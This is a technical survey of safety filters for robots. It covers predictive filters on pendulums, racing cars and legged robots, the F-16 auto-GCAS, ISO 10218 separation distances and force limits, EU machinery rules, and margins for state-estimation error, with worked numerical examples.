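Real robots do not arrive exactly where the model predicts. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, and each step can bring the robot up to 1 centimetre closer to the wall than predicted, although its speed is as predicted. The filter can allow for this by tightening the constraints along the plan, requiring a clearance of 1 centimetre after one step, 2 after two steps and 7 at the end of a seven-step plan. The first step at full speed still passes, because its plan ends 30 centimetres from the wall. The second no longer passes, because its plan would end at the wall, so the filter starts to brake one step earlier.

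For the proof to hold, the margin has to grow along the plan. After one step, the robot may be 1 centimetre closer to the wall than planned, and so may every remaining point of the old plan. A point that was five steps ahead had a clearance of at least 5 centimetres. It is now four steps ahead and has at least 4 centimetres, which is all the filter requires there. The rest of the old plan therefore still meets the constraints as a six-step plan. It might not extend to seven steps, because the final clearance may have shrunk to 6 centimetres. The rule about shorter horizons also covers this case.

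Adding up the worst errors in this way soon becomes very cautious. Wabersich and Zeilinger take into account that the robot can correct an error while it is moving. They scale each constraint so that its limit is 1, and at step i of the plan they lower the limit to 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε(1 + √ρ + … + √ρ^{i−1}) = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ).

Here ε is the allowance for one step's error, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly a feedback controller pulls the robot back towards its plan. If ρ is small, old errors fade and the margin soon levels off, but as ρ gets close to 1, the errors accumulate almost as they did in the corridor. The command limits shrink in the same way, to keep some braking or steering in reserve for corrections.

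The simulated example uses ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. The limits are then 2% tighter after one step and about 38% tighter after twenty, the length of the horizon. After 58 steps, nothing would be left of the constraint set. A longer horizon normally makes a filter more permissive, but with an uncertain model this tightening limits how far the designer can extend it.

The theorem behind the method is that for every ε there is a bound on the model error small enough for the filter to keep the system within its limits with a chosen probability, provided a plan exists at the start. The theorem does not give the size of this bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest lowering it until every simulation in a sufficiently large sample meets the constraints, so in practice the guarantee depends on a bound chosen by sampling.

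The simulated system is a pendulum that hangs down and has to learn to swing up and stand upright without turning more than 5 degrees past the top. At first the learner has data only from around the hanging position. The terminal set is also there, and consists of the states in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and turning at no more than 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller applies no torque. The filter therefore allows a move towards the top only if it has a plan for getting back to the bottom within 20 steps. The plan may pass only through states where the model's uncertainty is below a limit, so the pendulum can go further as the learner collects more data. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds in all, the pendulum stood upright without having broken a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without a filter, the same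 learner broke the constraints.

### The car on the track

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to a real 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The six state variables are the car's two position coordinates, its heading, two velocity components and its rate of turning. The commands are the steering angle and the drive or brake signal. The failure set contains every state in which a front corner of the car is beyond the edge of the track. Because the car drives close to the limit of its grip, the model includes the sideways forces on the tyres, which depend on how far the tyres slip.

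Requiring the car to be able to stop within each plan would have made the plans long, so the researchers chose a terminal set in which the car keeps moving, near the centre line, pointing roughly forwards and close to a fixed speed. They computed this set before the car went on the track. They first worked out how the car would have to steer to follow the centre line steadily at each of 21 curvatures, from a sharp left-hand bend to a sharp right-hand one with a radius of 40 centimetres. They then approximated the equations of motion near each of these 21 states with linear ones. An optimisation program searched for a single steering and throttle rule, together with the largest ellipsoid of states that the rule would keep the car inside at all 21 curvatures.

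The linear equations are only approximate, so a second program checked the result against the full model. It searched for a state inside the ellipsoid and a curvature within the range that would make the car leave the ellipsoid in the next step. If it had found one, the researchers would have shrunk the ellipsoid and tried again. They ran the search 1,000 times from random starting points and found no such state. This is good evidence, though the search could have missed a small region of exceptions.

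The check also assumes a bend of constant curvature. The track was made of such segments joined together, and the steady state that the rule aims for shifts abruptly at each joint. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly hold at the joints, but consider it adequate in practice because the car coped with the changes. They also used a rule of thumb to choose how far ahead on the track to read the curvature for the terminal set.

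On the track, the filter made a new plan 80 times a second, each covering the next 60 steps, or three quarters of a second of driving. Motion-capture cameras supplied the car's position and heading, so this experiment was not a demanding test of state estimation. A laptop did the calculations and sent the commands by radio.

In one experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick. For the first part of a lap, the person drove sensibly, and the filter's commands stayed close to the driver's. Then the driver deliberately failed to turn into corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter changed both the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed within the track for the whole lap.

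In the other experiment, a neural network learned to drive by imitating an expert, a predictive controller that maximises progress along the track. After each round of driving, the expert controller computed the action it would have taken in each state the network had visited, and the network trained on those actions before driving again. In the first round, the network tried to cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly. By the fourth or fifth round, the network drove close to the expert's line with almost no major interventions.

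Tearle and colleagues show the interventions as colours along the car's path, but report no count of interventions or track violations. The study therefore demonstrates that the filter can run on a fast machine, but does not measure how often it fails. A count of violations would have been informative because the researchers made the track limits and the terminal constraint soft, so the optimiser could break them, with a penalty, if it found no other solution. This ensures that the optimiser always has a solution, though that solution may let the car leave the track.

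### Getting back after a violation

A predictive filter's problem can become infeasible, for example when a bump pushes the robot into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. The usual remedy is to use soft constraints. The filter replaces each limit c(x_i) ≤ 0 with c(x_i) ≤ ξ_i, where the slack ξ_i is zero or positive, and adds a penalty for slack to the quantity it minimises. If the penalty is suitable and heavy enough, the softened problem gives the same command as the original whenever the original has a solution. However, Wabersich and colleagues warn that the slack may never return to zero.

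For example, a plan might violate a limit by 10 centimetres at its fifth step. One cycle later, the rest of that plan has the same violation at its fourth step. The total violation is unchanged, and the problem does not require the next plan to reduce it.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) solves this with two changes. The first tightens the limits progressively along the plan, so the same physical violation needs more slack at the fifth step than at the fourth. The slack therefore falls as the violation moves toward the start of the plan. The second handles plans that cannot reach the terminal set in time. It evaluates a control barrier function at the last state of the plan, and whenever that state is outside the terminal set, it must be possible to lower the function's value at the next step.

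If the terminal term is weighted heavily enough, these changes ensure that the smallest total slack falls in every cycle until it reaches or approaches zero. This total is a discrete-time control barrier function, which gives the method its name. In each cycle, the filter solves one problem to find the smallest slacks, then a second to find the command nearest to the nominal one that needs no more slack than that. The first problem depends only on the state, so the filter can solve it while the nominal controller is still computing its command.

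The guarantee covers a limited region around the safe states and assumes that no further disturbance arrives. In a simulation, a car with a target speed of 5 metres per second had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line. The researchers started it from the outermost states in which the method should still work, and in every run they show, it returned to the safe states. They did not test the method on hardware. Its usefulness also depends on what lies beyond the limit. A car can return to its lane after crossing a painted line, but if the limit is a wall, a robot that crosses it has already collided.

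### Jerks and drift

The filter in the corridor let the robot run at full speed for two steps and then braked as hard as it could. It braked abruptly because its objective compares only the first command with the nominal one and ignores what comes later. Near a constraint, this can cause chattering, a rapid alternation between the nominal command and the filter's correction. The filter pushes the robot back from the boundary, the next nominal command is safe and passes, and the robot returns to the boundary, where the filter pushes it back again.

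Chattering can undermine safety as well as comfort. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) explains that engineers usually fit the model and its error bounds to data without such fast changes of command, so the bounds may not hold when the commands oscillate. It proposes a longer prediction horizon as a remedy. Tearle and colleagues added a penalty on changes of command from one step to the next. They made this penalty much smaller than the one for departing from the driver's wishes, to avoid needless corrections of safe driving.

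Knowing the nominal controller's future commands would help more than either measure. Wabersich and colleagues tested this on their upright pendulum, using a nominal controller that commanded maximum torque in alternating directions for six seconds and then behaved well. A hypothetical filter given all the commands in advance changed them only during the first 1.8 seconds, which it used to bring the pendulum into a position from which the later commands were harmless. None of the practical filters did nearly as well. Among them, the predictive filter with a horizon of 20 steps departed least from the nominal commands, and the one with a horizon of 2 departed most.

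A filter can keep every constraint and still let the robot drift within them, like the cart in the previous section. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a constraint to prevent this. Each plan has a cost that measures how far the robot strays from a chosen state or path. In each cycle, this cost must fall by at least a set fraction of what the last step contributed. With a suitable terminal cost, the rest of the old plan meets this requirement, so the proof that a plan exists still holds. The robot then converges to the chosen state or path whatever the nominal controller proposes. The nominal controller loses some freedom because the filter's designer now decides where the robot ends up, so the method suits a lane-keeping assistant better than a robot that is supposed to explore.

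### Computing time and robots with legs

A control barrier function needs only a small quadratic program, but a predictive filter with a nonlinear model has to solve a problem with dozens of linked steps within each control cycle. In the pendulum example, the calculation grew by several orders of magnitude. The racing car's computer had 12.5 milliseconds per cycle and met this limit by refining the previous solution a little each time. While the computer is working, the robot usually continues with its previous command, so at 3 metres per second it travels 30 centimetres during a calculation that takes a tenth of a second. A filter that plans from the position at the start of the calculation would then brake one step too late.

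One response is to have a slow filter adjust the plan while a fast controller keeps the robot steady. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes this arrangement on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The nominal planner proposes where each foot should land. The filter, running on an external computer connected by a cable, moves any foothold that would put the foot on an object, and it can also steer the body round larger obstacles. A learned walking policy on the robot follows the footholds at 50 cycles per second and keeps the robot balanced even when the filter is late. With a horizon of eight, the longer of the two tested, the filter responded to obstacles earlier and corrected the steps less strongly. All the hardware runs succeeded. However, the robot can still tread on an object that moves onto a foothold before the filter updates it.

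A year earlier, *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025) combined the two families of filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The filter's plan had to satisfy a barrier constraint that accounts for the robot's outline and heading. A person steered the robot among fixed obstacles for 100 seconds by moving a goal point, without regard to safety. When the gap between two obstacles was too narrow for the robot at its current heading, the filter found a plan that turned it and took it through sideways, and the robot's outline on the floor stayed within the safe region. A filter that checks only the current command could easily have stopped in front of the gap, as the robot in the previous section stopped at the disc. A single 100-second run among fixed obstacles is weak evidence of how often the method would fail in a busy room.

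### One fixed manoeuvre: the F-16

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a simpler system related to these filters, the automatic ground collision avoidance system. It protects pilots who have lost consciousness under high acceleration, lost their orientation or become absorbed in a target. Its only backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at about five times the acceleration of gravity.

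While the pilot flies, a computer continually simulates the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the simulated path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and hands the aircraft back. Because the computer simulates only one plan, it has no optimisation problem to solve and cannot run out of time looking for a solution. However, it cannot find an escape that requires a turn, for instance along a narrow valley. The designers considered it more important to avoid unwanted interference than to avoid collisions, so the system acts very late, after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

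By 2019 the programme had credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and later counts are higher. A pull-up can't help with an engine failure, and the system is inactive when the landing gear is down because every landing would otherwise trigger it. In June 2020 an F-16 pilot struck an antenna array short of the runway while landing at night at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. He later ejected, but the ejection seat malfunctioned and he died.

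The comparison with the terrain map also relies on the aircraft's estimate of its position. If that estimate is off by a few hundred metres, the computer may check the pull-up against the wrong side of a ridge.

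## An industrial arm beside a worker: the protective stop

Factories protect people from robot arms much as the F-16 protects its pilot, with one fixed manoeuvre, the protective stop, and a test for when to start it. In a protective stop, the arm brakes automatically and stands still. In speed and separation monitoring, the test is the distance to the nearest person. The robot slows as someone approaches and stops before that person can reach it. Power and force limiting, the other common method, allows contact but keeps the arm's speed and force low enough that it should not injure anyone.

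*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual layout of speed and separation monitoring. The robot runs at full speed while the person is in a green zone, slows down when the person enters a yellow zone, and stops when the person enters a red zone. The nominal controller is the arm's ordinary program, which needs no information about people.

### The rules in force

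Both methods belong to ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The part on complete robot cells, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), replaces the 2011 edition and incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people. The British version of the part on the robot itself, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), also replaces a 2011 edition. ISO/TS 15066, titled *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), is still current but due for revision, and ISO has started work on a new document about the forces and pressures that a human body can bear.

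The 2025 text avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can verify only a whole application, meaning the arm with its tool, workpiece and task. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, a small but harmful load, with a box of paper tissues, a large but harmless one. The text applies only to workplaces closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults.

### How far away is far enough

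The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) lists its terms as ISO/TS 15066 defines them:

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the engineer uses 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. The table applies the formula to an arm that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds at constant deceleration.

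| Term | What it allows for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | the person's approach while the system reacts and the robot brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | the robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | the robot's travel while it brakes | 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m |
| C | intrusion: how far a body part, such as an outstretched hand, can get past the sensor's boundary before detection | 0.20 m |
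| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m |
| S_p | total | 1.21 m |

The 2025 standard has a binding annex on this distance. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) say in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* that the revision refined the calculation, so the designer of a new cell has to take the details from the annex.

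More than half of the 1.21 metres comes from the person, who keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds. The arm moves only 0.25 metres. The braking distance was enough for the corridor robot because walls do not move.

A faster robot needs a longer distance because it travels further while braking and takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to approach. At 2 metres per second and with the same braking force, the arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop, and the required distance grows to 2.24 metres. Engineers can also fix the distance and solve the formula for the speed. With a person 1 metre away, this arm may move towards them at up to 0.75 metres per second. If the person is closer than 0.48 metres, it may not move towards them.

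*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* applies the same formula to the UR10e, a common arm for shared workspaces, and gets only 0.236 metres. That figure leaves out the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. It is also based on the arm stopping from 5 metres per second within 5 centimetres and 0.1 seconds. At constant deceleration, stopping in that time takes 25 centimetres, which would bring the total to 0.436 metres. The assumed reaction time is 4 milliseconds, or two cycles of the arm's controller. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes 33 milliseconds per frame, which alone adds another 0.22 metres at these speeds.

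Unlike most of the filters described so far, the formula has a term for sensor error, and the engineer has to supply its value. If the camera can misplace a person by 0.3 metres instead of 0.1, the distance in the example becomes 1.41 metres.

No reasonable safety margin can account for a person the camera cannot see. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes a robot arm that used a depth camera to measure the distances between points on its own body and points on a person's. This restricted the arm less than a single stop zone around the robot's base, but anything that blocked the camera's view could cause errors in the estimated position of the person's body.

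### Performance levels

A correctly calculated distance does not protect the worker if the scanner has failed and the robot keeps moving. Another binding annex of the 2025 text therefore covers the performance of safety functions, which engineers commonly rate on the ISO 13849 scale. The scale has five performance levels, from a to e, each corresponding to a range of probabilities that the safety function will fail dangerously in a given hour. At level d the probability is below one in a million, or less than one expected dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous operation.

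The level applies to the whole chain, from the sensor through the control logic to the brakes, and the chain's failure rate is the sum of its parts' rates. If the scanner fails dangerously 3 times in ten million hours, the logic 2 times and the brakes 4 times, the chain fails dangerously 9 times and just reaches level d. If the brakes failed twice as often, the chain would drop to level c.

The earlier rule required robots to meet level d and to have an architecture in which no single fault disables the safety function, which usually means two channels that check each other. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the control-system maker KEBA, the new edition no longer requires that architecture if the failure probability is low enough. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the new edition also creates a class of very weak robots, for which level b is usually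 enough.

A performance level describes how reliably the equipment carries out its function, not whether the engineer chose the right function. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the example arm takes to react and stop. If the arm starts to react when the runner is 1.21 metres away, the two meet before the arm stops, even though every component works as specified.

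### Contact at limited force

Power and force limiting replaces the separation distance with a limit on how hard the arm may hit or press the worker. ISO distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm presses the body part against something solid.

A simple collision model shows why this matters. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k, and assume that all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it. If the force must stay below F, the arm's speed must stay below

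v = F/√(μk), where μ = m_r m_h/(m_r + m_h).

Here m_r is the moving mass of the arm and m_h is the mass of the body part. With illustrative values of a 150-newton force limit, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, a 10-kilogram arm and a 2.5-kilogram body part, the reduced mass μ is 2 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 0.47 metres per second. If a table stops the body part from moving away, μ rises to the arm's full 10 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 0.21 metres per second. The motors must also stop pushing, or the force will keep rising after the impact.

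ISO's annex on contact limits is guidance, while its annex on separation distance is binding. Sirris' *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications* explains that ISO/TS 15066 set limits and calculation methods but gave no specific guidance on testing. ISO has since published methods for measuring the forces and pressures of such contacts. Pressure needs its own limit because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area.

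A cell can combine the two methods. The KUKA arm in *Safe physical HRI* began to slow when a person came within 1.58 metres, and the researchers calculated its reduced speed from the force limits.

### What the distance costs

Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators, the companies that build robot cells. In it, 75% of respondents said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

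A large protective field allows the arm to move fast, but it may extend into a passage, where passers-by repeatedly trigger stops. A small field causes few stops, but the arm has to move more slowly or brake harder. Bajrami and colleagues recorded this foot traffic with a depth camera over several production shifts. Their software replayed the recorded movements against each possible field, counted the stops each would have caused, and chose the field that lost the least total time to stops and reduced speed.

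In one production cell, this cut the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. For the arm in the worked example, the same cut would lower the permitted speed from about 1.55 to 1.25 metres per second, so productivity would improve only if fewer stops saved more time than the slower motion lost. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells in the trial. Confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data, and two cells are too few to reliably predict the gain elsewhere.

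The existing laser scanner still triggers the stop, and the camera plays no part in it. A safety engineer reviews the proposed field before anyone installs it. A tracking error can therefore produce a poor recommendation but cannot leave a worker unprotected. The two companies required this arrangement before the trial could begin. Even so, no other company agreed to take part, and these two were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

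Larger gains come from laboratories. Bajrami and colleagues cite work by Scalera and colleagues, who recalculated the zones while the robot moved. Their method reduced task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed implementation of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with another method that adapts its zones. They assumed idealised perception of the person.

### A barrier function instead of the fixed rule

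Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tried a control barrier function on a UR10e that hung from the ceiling. Their barrier is

h = d_min − C,

where d_min is the smallest distance that would occur if the arm braked after its reaction time while the person kept the same acceleration. C is a minimum distance of 0.25 metres. This is again a barrier built from a braking manoeuvre, like the one for the robot at the wall, except that the obstacle now moves. An earlier barrier from 2020, which Parma and colleagues took as their starting point, served power and force limiting and used only the current distance.

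The test compared two controllers using the new barrier with one using the fixed rule. Each ran for 15,000 simulated seconds, with the same recorded human movements as input.

| Controller | Laps completed | Points on the path reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, slows or stops on its path | 41 | 100% |
| CBF, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.91% |
| CBF, can slow down, limited deviation from the path | 789 | 92.91% |

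The barrier inequality alone doesn't explain the difference. The fixed rule assumed that the person was approaching at 1.6 metres per second, while the new controllers used measured speed and acceleration and could also dodge. Testing the fixed rule with measured speeds would have shown how much of the gain came from better information. The lost accuracy also matters, since an arm that misses 7% of its points may fail to pick up some parts.

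In tests with a live person, h became negative when the person moved quickly towards the arm. At some of those moments the arm was still moving towards the person, because it could not reverse immediately. Parma and colleagues call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger C, which would reduce the gain in speed. Their measurements do not support their conclusion that the framework mathematically guarantees safety. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant, but a person can change it faster than the arm can respond.

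The solver also missed its deadline in 0.0004% of the control cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. When this happens, the arm repeats its previous command for 2 milliseconds. That may well be harmless, but anyone seeking performance level d for this controller would have to prove that it is.

### Robots that fall when they stop

A protective stop makes sense for an arm bolted to the floor because its brakes can hold the joints without power, whereas a walking humanoid that loses power falls.

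A two-legged robot balances like a pole standing on end. In the simplest model, with the centre of mass 1 metre above the ground, any lean doubles about every 0.22 seconds unless the robot corrects it. To stop from a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the robot has to put a foot about 0.32 metres ahead of its centre of mass. The motors, sensors and software must all work during that step and for as long as the robot stands. Standing still is therefore a safe end to the backup manoeuvre only while the robot has power and its balance controller works. A fall can also reach further than the arm's protective distance. A robot 1.7 metres tall that topples forwards may hit someone standing 1.5 metres away.

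The engineers' association IEEE (2025) reported that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or that stay upright without active control. According to the British standards body BSI, there is a gap in factories because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial settings.

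ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under review. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a company in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. It excludes robots whose travel a person controls directly, and all use in homes or public places. ISO plans a separate second part on integrating such robots into a workplace.

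### European law and safety functions that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it repeals the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to a paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly. According to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, the regulation contains requirements for AI-driven and autonomous machines because the directive did not cover them adequately.

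Manufacturers must have an independent body assess conformity for six categories of product. According to a European Parliament summary, two of the six concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. On this wording, a learned person detector that triggers the stop might need outside assessment, but a learned policy that moves the arm does not if a conventional scanner and stop circuit protect the worker. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a neural network that the manufacturer trains once and never changes after sale.

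*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changes how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which would have applied separately, will instead move into the Machinery Regulation, so that a manufacturer should not have to go through two assessments. The text of Regulation 2026/1744, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the European Commission to adopt the additions in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028. The additions must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation,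 manufacturers can show conformity by following those adopted under the AI Act.

The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects to the delay. It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and there is no record to show why. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime. But unless the Commission acts early, outside assessors will judge learned safety functions for about eighteen months before the AI Act's more detailed requirements become binding for machinery.

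## A four-legged robot with drifting odometry: errors in the state estimate

The separation formula for industrial arms allows a few centimetres for errors in measured positions, but a walking robot that estimates its position only from its own movements, a method called odometry, can be wrong by metres. Its software adds up the motion measured by joint and acceleration sensors, so small errors accumulate. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) tested a Unitree Go2 whose odometry consistently underestimated the distance walked, by up to 18%.

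Suppose a robot with this error starts 10.9 metres from a wall marked on its map, runs towards it at 3 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. After the robot has run 10 metres, its odometry gives 8.2. The wall is now 0.9 metres away, which is the braking distance, but the state estimate puts it 2.7 metres away, so the filter lets the robot keep running. When the robot hits the wall, the estimated distance is still almost 2 metres. The filter would not start to brake until 1.3 metres past the wall. If the speed estimate is also 18% too low, the filter calculates a braking distance of 0.6 metres instead of 0.9 and would brake even later.

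Throughout the run, the filter's inequality holds for the estimated state and its program has a solution, so no alarm goes off.

As with an inaccurate rangefinder, the filter can brake for the worst position that fits the estimate. If the odometry underestimates the true distance by at most 18%, a reading of 8.2 metres means the robot has walked between 8.2 and 10 metres, and the filter has to assume 10. This margin grows by about 22 centimetres with every metre on the odometer. At a reading of 50 metres it is about 11 metres, and the robot can no longer go near anything on its map, even if its odometry happens to be right. A margin can therefore make up for drift only over short distances. On longer routes, something else, such as a recognised landmark, has to correct the position estimate from time to time.

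### A margin calculated from an error bound

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, put this margin into a general inequality. Suppose the true state x is never further than ε from the estimate x̂. The filter can evaluate the CBF condition only at x̂, so it has to allow for the most that each term could change between x̂ and x. Let K_f, K_α and K_g be the largest rates at which L_f h, α(h) and L_g h change with the state. A measurement-robust CBF then requires

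L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u − ε(K_f + K_α + K_g‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

Any command that satisfies this condition also satisfies the plain CBF inequality at the true state, as long as the estimation error is within the bound. When ε = 0, the condition reduces to the plain inequality.

For the velocity-controlled robot at the wall, K_f and K_g are zero and K_α is the gain γ. The condition becomes

u ≥ −γ(p̂ − ε),

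so the filter subtracts ε from the estimated distance and otherwise works as before. With a bound of 0.4 metres, the robot stops when its estimated distance is 0.4 metres, which means anywhere from 0 to 0.8 metres from the wall.

The term with ‖u‖ matters for robots on which the effect of a command depends on the state. On a Segway, for instance, the effect of a motor torque on the lean depends on how far the machine is already leaning. If the lean is uncertain, so is the effect of the torque, and a larger torque increases that uncertainty, so the filter can't always solve a problem by commanding a larger input.

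For this reason a large error can leave the inequality without a solution. Even with unlimited motors, ε has to be smaller than at least one of two quantities:

‖L_g h(x̂)‖/K_g or (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)))/(K_f + K_α).

If ε is below the first threshold, the command affects h by more than the uncertainty in that effect. The robot is safe enough without any command if ε is below the second. A barrier that is valid with perfect measurements can fail both tests somewhere in the safe set.

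Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, ran the first hardware test, on a modified Segway that had to stay behind a line 2 metres from its origin. A Segway must roll forwards a little before it can lean back and slow down, so they combined the margin with a barrier built from a braking manoeuvre. A stereo camera supplied the position, while wheel encoders and an inertial sensor supplied the speed, lean and rate of lean. Comparison with a motion-capture system showed that all of these except the position were accurate, so they added a margin of 0.4 metres for the position alone.

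They then drove the Segway towards the line at 1 metre per second. With the plain filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the real Segway crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the margin, both stayed behind it. The results show a single run of each filter, which is enough to demonstrate the failure but gives little evidence of how reliably the margin prevents it.

### A margin chosen without a bound

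*Safety Under State Uncertainty*, by Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), starts from the effect of the error on the command. The robot should receive the command that suits its true state, and instead it receives the one that suits the estimate. The filter can treat the difference as a disturbance at the motors. Their robust CBF requires

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ k₁‖L_g h(x̂)‖ + k₂‖L_g h(x̂)‖²,

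with two positive constants that the designer picks. No error bound appears in it.

To see what the constants do, write y for ‖L_g h‖ and suppose the command is wrong by at most d. In the worst case the error makes h fall faster by yd, so the margin left over is

k₁y + k₂y² − yd.

If d is no larger than k₁, this is never negative, and the robot stays in the original safe set. If d is larger, the robot may leave the safe set, but the designer can calculate how far: the margin h can drop no lower than −(d − k₁)²/(4k₂). With α(h) = h and both constants equal to 1, h can fall to −0.06 for a command error of 1.5 and to −1 for an error of 3.

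If the controller's command changes by at most K per unit change in the state, a state error of ε causes a command error of at most Kε, and the original safe set holds as long as ε ≤ k₁/K. Larger constants should allow larger errors, but they can also make the controller react more steeply, which increases K. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small constants and raising them gradually.

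Without command limits, every CBF is also a robust CBF, so a solution exists even where the measurement-robust inequality has none. However, the designer has to guess the robust CBF's two constants. In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to stay within a corridor 2 metres wide while its nominal controller steered it towards a path that weaved far outside. The researchers shifted the state estimate so that the robot always seemed safer than it was. With the plain CBF, errors of only 0.1 in each state variable were enough for the robot to leave the corridor. With both constants set to 2, the robot stayed inside, but with the same 0.1 errors it kept close to the middle and did not follow the path at all.

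A designer can build the filter without knowing the bound ε, but needs it to determine whether the robot will stay in the original safe set, or how far outside it may go.

### One command for every possible state

Both of these filters evaluate the condition at the estimate and add a margin. A set-based filter instead looks for one command that satisfies the plain CBF inequality in every state the robot might be in. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, show how much a margin can waste. Their example has one state variable:

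x′ = x(x² − 1.05²) + (1 − x²)u,

with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h. The estimate is 1, and the true value is somewhere between 0.95 and 1.05. At exactly 1, the command has no effect on h, and the measurement-robust inequality has no solution. Yet u = 2 satisfies the plain inequality for every value in the range, and so does any command between about 0.48 and 2.47.

The margin rules out these commands because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. In each possible state, the inequality has the form au + b ≥ 0, where a is L_g h and b is L_f h + α(h). The lowest value of a occurs at x = 0.95 and the lowest value of b at x = 1.05, so no single state has both.

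Checking every possible state separately would mean infinitely many inequalities. Tan and colleagues plot each possible state as a point (a, b) and draw the smallest convex shape around all the points. This adds no restriction, because a command that satisfies the inequality at two points also satisfies it everywhere on the line between them. If the shape is a polygon, duality, a result from optimisation theory, turns the infinite list into a quadratic program with a few extra variables. For most robots the shape has curved edges, so the filter encloses it in a polygon or ellipse, and a tighter enclosure rules out fewer safe commands. In a simulation of a double integrator, the filter with a 16-sided polygon kept the system in the safe set at every error level tested, while the measurement-robust filter had no solution once the error in each variable could exceed 0.1.

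Tan and colleagues cannot yet guarantee recursive feasibility, which a predictive filter gets from its terminal set.

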